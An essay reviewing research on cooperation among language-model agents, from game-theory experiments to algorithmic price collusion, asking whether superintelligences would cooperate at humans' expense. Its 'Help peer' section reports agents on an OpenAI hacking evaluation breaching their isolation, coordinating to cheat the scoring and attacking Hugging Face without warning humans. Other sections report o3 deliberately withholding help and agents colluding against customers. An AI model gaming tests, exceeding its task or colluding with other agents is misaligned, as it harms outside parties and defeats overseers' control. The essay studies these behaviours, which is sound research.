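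GovSim also gives every agent equal rights, but humans living among superintelligences would probably not have equal rights in practice. Some newer designs drop this assumption. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026) has agents elect leaders, and *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* gives one agent the formal right to take everything left in the pool.

### Whether stronger models cooperate more

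An agent can ruin a fishery because it is greedy or because it can't calculate a sustainable catch. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, tried to separate these two causes of failure by letting agents help each other without sacrificing anything. Ten copies of one model each hold different pieces of information and need pieces from the others to finish their tasks. Sending a piece carries no penalty, the sender keeps its own copy, and the instructions tell every agent to maximise the group's total revenue. A simple program that asks for everything it needs and answers every request completes about 204 tasks in 20 rounds.

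None of the eight models came close to that in five runs each. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 79 per cent of it and Claude Sonnet 4 reached 65 per cent. OpenAI's o3 reached only 17 per cent, although the weaker o3-mini reached 50. General ability and performance were only weakly correlated (0.16), but eight models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship in either direction.

To find out why o3 did so badly, Yadav and colleagues used software to automate one side of each exchange at a time. When the software answered every request, o3 reached 95 per cent of the maximum, so it could do the tasks. When the software made the requests and o3 only had to answer, it reached 15 per cent. They concluded that o3 was withholding help, and found private notes in which agents treated withholding as a deliberate strategy.

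The conclusion is less secure for o3-mini. It too fell to 17 per cent when the software made the requests, but in the ordinary version it had sent truthful information about 95 times for every 100 requests. The many automatic requests may have changed how it behaved. A small bonus for sharing fixed much of the problem for models that withheld information. Superintelligences that could benefit from each other's help would already have an incentive to share, so this failure may matter less for them than for a team with only an instruction to cooperate.

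In the widest comparison, *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026), 25 models played 38 standard games. In the games that test cooperation, the cooperation rate ranged from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. Humans cooperate about 37 per cent of the time in a prisoner's dilemma played once.

Newer models didn't consistently cooperate more. Among OpenAI's small models, cooperation fell from 50 per cent for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano, although the larger and later GPT-5.4 cooperated 48 per cent of the time. Google's models rose from 8 per cent for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 57 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash. Anthropic's larger models cooperated about 70 per cent of the time and its small ones about 40 per cent. A model's developer predicted its cooperation better than its size or generation did.

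These figures call for caution because the nine most advanced models played each game only once against each opponent, and those opponents were all fixed strategies, such as one that always defects. The cheaper models also played one another. A model that returns whatever it receives will look more cooperative against more cooperative opponents, so part of the range could come from differences in opponents.

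Stronger models seem better at judging whom to cooperate with. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026), Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT 5.2 cooperated about 91 per cent of the time with generous partners and 18 per cent with extortionate ones. They responded more strongly to a partner's strategy than did models that don't reason step by step before answering. The evidence as a whole supports Trivedi and colleagues' claim that greater capability doesn't automatically bring cooperation, but it gives no sign that capability destroys cooperation.

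### The last round

Affonso's games usually last ten rounds, and the players know this from the start. In the main prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 3 points a round if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Suppose the partner plays tit-for-tat, cooperating first and then copying the player's previous move. A player that always defects gets 5 + 9 × 1 = 14 points, and one that always cooperates gets 30. A player that cooperates for nine rounds and defects in the tenth gets 27 + 5 = 32, because the partner has no chance to respond.

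| Share of moves that were cooperative (%) | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 Nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 71.5 | 56.2 | 1.5 |
| After the partner cooperated | 92.8 | 77.5 | 2.1 |
| After the partner defected | 4.5 | 2.8 | 1.0 |
| In the tenth round | 56.9 | 0 | below 2.7 |

Gemini 3 Pro behaved much as a selfish but clever player would, cooperating in more than half of its games until the ninth round and in none in the tenth. GPT-5 Nano defected throughout, a selfish strategy that gave up most of the points available from a partner that reciprocates. Claude Opus 4.6 often cooperated even when it could no longer gain by it. Its written reasoning mentioned fairness, but Affonso acknowledges that the model may simply not have applied the argument for defecting at the end.

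This matters because humans would be in something like a last round with superintelligences that no longer needed their labour or feared their retaliation. Gemini 3 Pro would have looked trustworthy to anyone who watched only the first nine rounds. A more capable successor to Opus might keep valuing fairness if Opus really does, but if Opus has merely overlooked an opportunity, the successor will probably notice it.

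Forgiveness also matters, even between well-meaning AIs. Suppose two agents both follow Opus's average rates, cooperating with probability 0.928 after the other cooperates and 0.045 after it defects. If a share *x* of moves are cooperative in one round, the share in the next is 0.928*x* + 0.045(1 − *x*). Starting from full cooperation, it falls to about 59 per cent by the tenth round. With the rates for Gemini 3 Flash, which cooperated 83.6 per cent of the time after cooperation but only 0.3 per cent after defection, it falls to about 21 per cent. These results are calculated, not observed in the experiment, and real lapses aren't spread so evenly. But a treaty that two AIs both wanted could fail if they punish every lapse and rarely resume cooperating.

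A longer memory can also reduce cooperation. In *The Memory Curse* (2026), the open model GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 99 per cent of the time in a repeated prisoner's dilemma when it saw one past round, but only 25 per cent when it saw 80. Three other models cooperated in almost every round regardless of how many past rounds they saw.

### Reading code and bargaining for an owner

The language models that wrote and read programs for Lin and colleagues estimated what the other player's program would do, without having to match texts or search for proofs. They then revised their own programs using the score and tests of whether the code ran. Earlier work by Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) relied on the models' ordinary ability to reason about code when prompted.

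A model's reading of a program is only an estimate, though, and a rival could write code that looks cooperative but isn't. Lin and colleagues mostly used games in which the players want to coordinate, so the players had little reason to mislead each other. The experiments show that agents can make some use of each other's code without proving anything about it, but they don't show how well this works against a deceptive rival.

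A model's willingness to cooperate poorly predicts what it will demand in bargaining. When Affonso's models had to divide a sum, their average demands were between 32 and 51 per cent, whether or not they usually cooperated in a prisoner's dilemma. Hadfield and Koh cite one experiment in which language models bargained roughly as economic theory predicts, and another in which some models could get much better deals than others. A person with a weaker negotiating agent may therefore lose out without knowing it.

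When two agents represent different people, their behaviour depends heavily on what those people ask for. Affonso cites research in which language models complied with 79 to 98 per cent of requests to act dishonestly, while humans complied with 42 per cent. If agents obey their owners this readily, their politeness in a laboratory is weak evidence of how they would behave on behalf of two hostile governments.

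Owners may also have a reason to make their agents stubborn. Hadfield and Koh note that owners benefit from sending a negotiator who is less desperate for a deal, and that an AI's preferences are much easier to choose than a human agent's. Suppose two owners are dividing 10 units and would normally get 5 each. If one tells its AI to reject anything below 6, the other does best to accept 4. If both give that instruction, there is no deal and both get nothing. The owners are in a commitment race before their AIs have even met, and smarter AIs couldn't reach a deal while they kept to their instructions.

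### Copies that help each other

Teams in these experiments usually consist of copies of one model. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), which uses GovSim, explains that in a mixed team some agents might lead or exploit others just because they were more capable. Using copies makes the results easier to interpret, but it leaves few direct comparisons between teams of copies and mixed teams. Affonso had 16 models play both themselves and each other, though the main results compare models and companies.

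Being copies is not enough to make agents cooperate. The o3 agents that failed to answer each other's requests were ten copies of the same model with the same instructions. In the earlier argument about uploads, copies would restrain themselves in a race if each valued the other's payoff more than half as much as its own. Copying a language model doesn't guarantee that the copies will value each other's payoffs this much, since each may pursue its own task and disregard the others' payoffs.

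Copies of an AI model can work well together when their tasks are compatible. Ars Technica's *Sixteen Claude AI agents working together created a new C compiler* (2026) describes a project in which 16 instances of Claude Opus 4.6 built a program that translates C code into machine code. The 100,000-line program took two weeks, nearly 2,000 sessions and about $20,000 of computing. All 16 instances worked on the same code and had no separate interests to reconcile, so the project is evidence about teamwork rather than about whether AIs with conflicting interests could reach agreements.

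In August 2026 Anthropic published experiments on larger groups, including one in which 45 agents could talk on a forum. The experiments showed that harmless quirks in individual agents could combine into failures of the whole group. According to *Notes on patterns and problems in emerging multiagent*, a forum summary of that work, the agents handled jobs much more easily when they could split them into independent parts. They didn't treat one another as peers with goals of their own. Superintelligences would presumably be better at this, but negotiating with an agent that has different goals is a different skill from dividing up a job.

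### "Help peer"

The strongest evidence of agents helping one another outside a planned experiment comes from an incident at OpenAI in July 2026. The company was running tens of thousands of agents, from several models, on a test of hacking skill. It meant to keep them apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for each other. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete properly, so they looked for a way to cheat the scoring. Around 700 then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, mainly to look for clues about how the scoring worked.

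At the Black Hat security conference, OpenAI showed an extract from one agent's reasoning that began "Help peer, but our task doesn't benefit". The agent then reasoned that the group might find a generally useful method if someone had time to spare. Goedecke, in *Help peer*, took this as bad news for the hope that AIs will avoid destructive competition. Goedecke argued that the agent was looking for a way that helping would benefit its own task, and that it didn't regard another instance's task as its own.

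METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 records of what individual agents did and thought. Two staff members from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research studied the records at OpenAI. They had AI tools label the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, allowing several motives per agent. The tools labelled 97 agents as wanting access to the scoring program or information about it, 89 as wanting solutions or records of earlier attempts, and only 21 as wanting to help peers, strengthen the group or return favours. The investigators didn't have time to check the labels in detail.

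Self-interest doesn't fully explain the agents' cooperation, however. METR found that agents usually shared discoveries with no clear benefit to their own tasks, and noticed no attempts to use others' work without contributing. Explicit trades were rare. Some agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to end their own runs, so that others could learn from the result. Several of these volunteers thought they could no longer pass, so they gave up little by volunteering. But one with plenty of time left hesitated, then agreed after others pressed it.

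Agents therefore joined the attack mainly to benefit their task, but also out of a general willingness to help. Shared identity isn't among the motives the tools labelled. It could still have played a part, since agents wrote about "the collective" and teamed up with agents that had the same task, which they called exact duplicates. *When models identify as a swarm* suggests that reading the message board may have led individual agents to increasingly see themselves as members of one group. METR's evidence doesn't rule this out, but it also suggests a simpler advantage of being alike. Agents often understood very terse messages at once, perhaps because similar models with similar tasks already shared the context.

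Cooperation was also easy for the agents, because a trick that fooled the scoring would have helped all of them and an agent lost almost nothing by sharing it. This is much closer to the situation Yadav and colleagues studied, where agents could help others without losing anything, than to a prisoner's dilemma. The result is encouraging for coordination among AIs that want the same thing, but it is weak evidence that two superintelligences with opposed goals could stop an arms race.

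Within days, the agents had invented some of the institutions such a treaty would need. They appointed owners for shared projects and let each other veto risky steps. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began to sign their messages cryptographically. These arrangements only partly worked. One agent announced a risky plan, allowed about 40 seconds for objections and went ahead when none came. Goedecke had warned that AIs with a strong shared identity would be easily deceived by anyone posing as another instance. Signatures would help against that, but at least one agent accepted a signed message without checking the signature.

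Like the shut-out deal, this cooperation served the AIs' aims and harmed others. Over 90 per cent of the agents already established on the message board joined the attack, and many recognised that it was outside their task. A few held back from particular steps. For example, one agent vetoed a plan to email a real researcher for access to data, and the agent that had proposed it complied. METR found no agent that tried to warn a human. The agents put passing a test above the interests of people who had no part in it, though they weren't trying to get rid of humans.

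### Prices that suit the sellers

Pricing software is an older and simpler example, with real customers. Two petrol stations deciding whether to keep prices high or cut them face a dilemma like the race between A and B, with price cuts in place of racing. But customers, unlike the humans in that race, are better off when the sellers fail to cooperate.

In 2020 Calvano and colleagues tested whether simple pricing programs would learn to keep prices high. Each program repeatedly chose a price, saw the resulting profit and adjusted. The programs couldn't communicate, and nobody instructed them to collude, but they settled on prices above the competitive level. When the researchers forced one program to undercut the other, the second cut its own price for a while, and both then gradually returned to the high price. The programs had learned to use temporary punishment, which is how the theory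 of repeated games predicts selfish sellers will keep prices up.

Assad and colleagues (2024) studied profit margins at German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Margins rose after adoption at stations with nearby competitors, but not at stations without any. Where two stations competed, margins rose only if both had adopted the software. This suggests that the software weakened competition, since a tool that only predicted demand better should also have helped stations with no rivals. The researchers had to infer which stations used the software from changes in how they set prices, so this evidence is less direct than evidence from laboratory experiments.

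Fish and colleagues (2024) found that pricing agents based on language models also set prices above the competitive level, and that seemingly harmless changes to the wording of their instructions affected how high those prices were. A company could therefore overcharge its customers without asking its agent to.

Economists disagree about why the simpler programs collude. Hadfield and Koh describe work by Abada and Lambin suggesting that the programs don't experiment enough to discover that undercutting is profitable. Forcing them to explore more pushes prices back towards the competitive level. Another study found that a few unlucky losses could teach all the trading programs to avoid trading aggressively. If such learning failures are the whole explanation, superintelligences would overcome them. But superintelligences could also work out that high prices were in their common interest and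 deliberately keep prices high.

This is the clearest evidence from present systems of software getting two rivals out of a prisoner's dilemma at the expense of people outside it. It is also a mild case, because customers can drive less or buy from a new competitor, and governments can regulate the software. If superintelligences reached a similar understanding over land or energy, humans might have none of these options.

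### Shopping agents

There is still little field evidence on how personal agents treat each other, though marketplaces are appearing in which AIs act for both buyers and sellers. Affonso cites an experiment in which shopping agents chose one fitness tracker, the Fitbit Inspire, in 45 per cent of purchases when they ran on Claude Sonnet 4, but only 6 per cent when they ran on GPT-5.1. If millions of buyers used the same model, its biases wouldn't cancel out, and prices would partly reflect those biases instead of the buyers' preferences.

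Copies of one model could also meet on opposite sides of a sale. *The Artificial Self* gives reasons to expect unusually good coordination between instances of an AI, but a commenter replied that this mostly applies to teams designed to work together. A shopping agent and a seller's bot have no obvious reason to share their reasoning with each other. If they did, for instance because they recognised each other as copies, they might reach deals faster, but they might also favour each other over the people they were supposed to represent.

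### From present agents to superintelligences

The cooperation in these experiments comes partly from training. Developers reward models for being helpful and fair, and Affonso's finding that which company built a model matters more than the model's size suggests that companies do this differently. High cooperation shows that developers can build fairly cooperative agents, at least at current levels of ability, but it can't show that a superintelligence would cooperate if its developers had trained it to win or if it had since rewritten its own goals.

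Low stakes are another difficulty. A model that gives up its place in Rehm's fishery loses nothing outside the game, and one that defects in the last round gains only points. People behave differently when real money or lives are involved, and AIs might too. The petrol station case and the attack on Hugging Face had real consequences, so they are more informative in this respect, but the petrol station software was very simple and the agents in the attack shared a goal.

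Small differences in the set-up can also reverse a result. Llama 3.3 70B cooperated in every round of the prisoner's dilemma in *The Memory Curse*. In Affonso's cooperation games, it cooperated only 14 per cent of the time after its partner had cooperated and 22 per cent after its partner had defected. Hadfield and Koh cite research that questions whether language models have stable preferences. A superintelligence able to pursue long plans would need more stable goals, so averages of present models' inconsistent behaviour may not predict its choices. More stable goals would make it a more reliable treaty partner and also make it harder to talk out of a bad plan.

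Language models are trained on texts that include economics textbooks and accounts of earlier experiments with people, so they may recognise a standard game such as the prisoner's dilemma and repeat the expected answer. Two superintelligences bargaining over control of energy or space would have no textbook answer to copy.

Theory best predicts how agents respond to each other. Capable models return cooperation, punish defection and in some cases stop cooperating when punishment becomes impossible. Theory is less accurate when agents ignore their own payoffs, as o3 did when it withheld help it could have given without lowering its own payoff, and as Claude Opus 4.6 did when it cooperated in the final round. Greater capability might remove both behaviours. Humans would benefit from agents no longer withholding help only if the agents' common goal was good for humans, and they might one day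 depend on the kind of restraint Claude Opus 4.6 showed.

Experimenters also choose the payoffs, and most of these games include no payoff for humans. GovSim's agents share their lake only with each other, and Affonso's models play against other programs. An experimenter could add a deal that shuts humans out and assign it any payoff, but the models' responses wouldn't show what real superintelligences would gain from such a deal.
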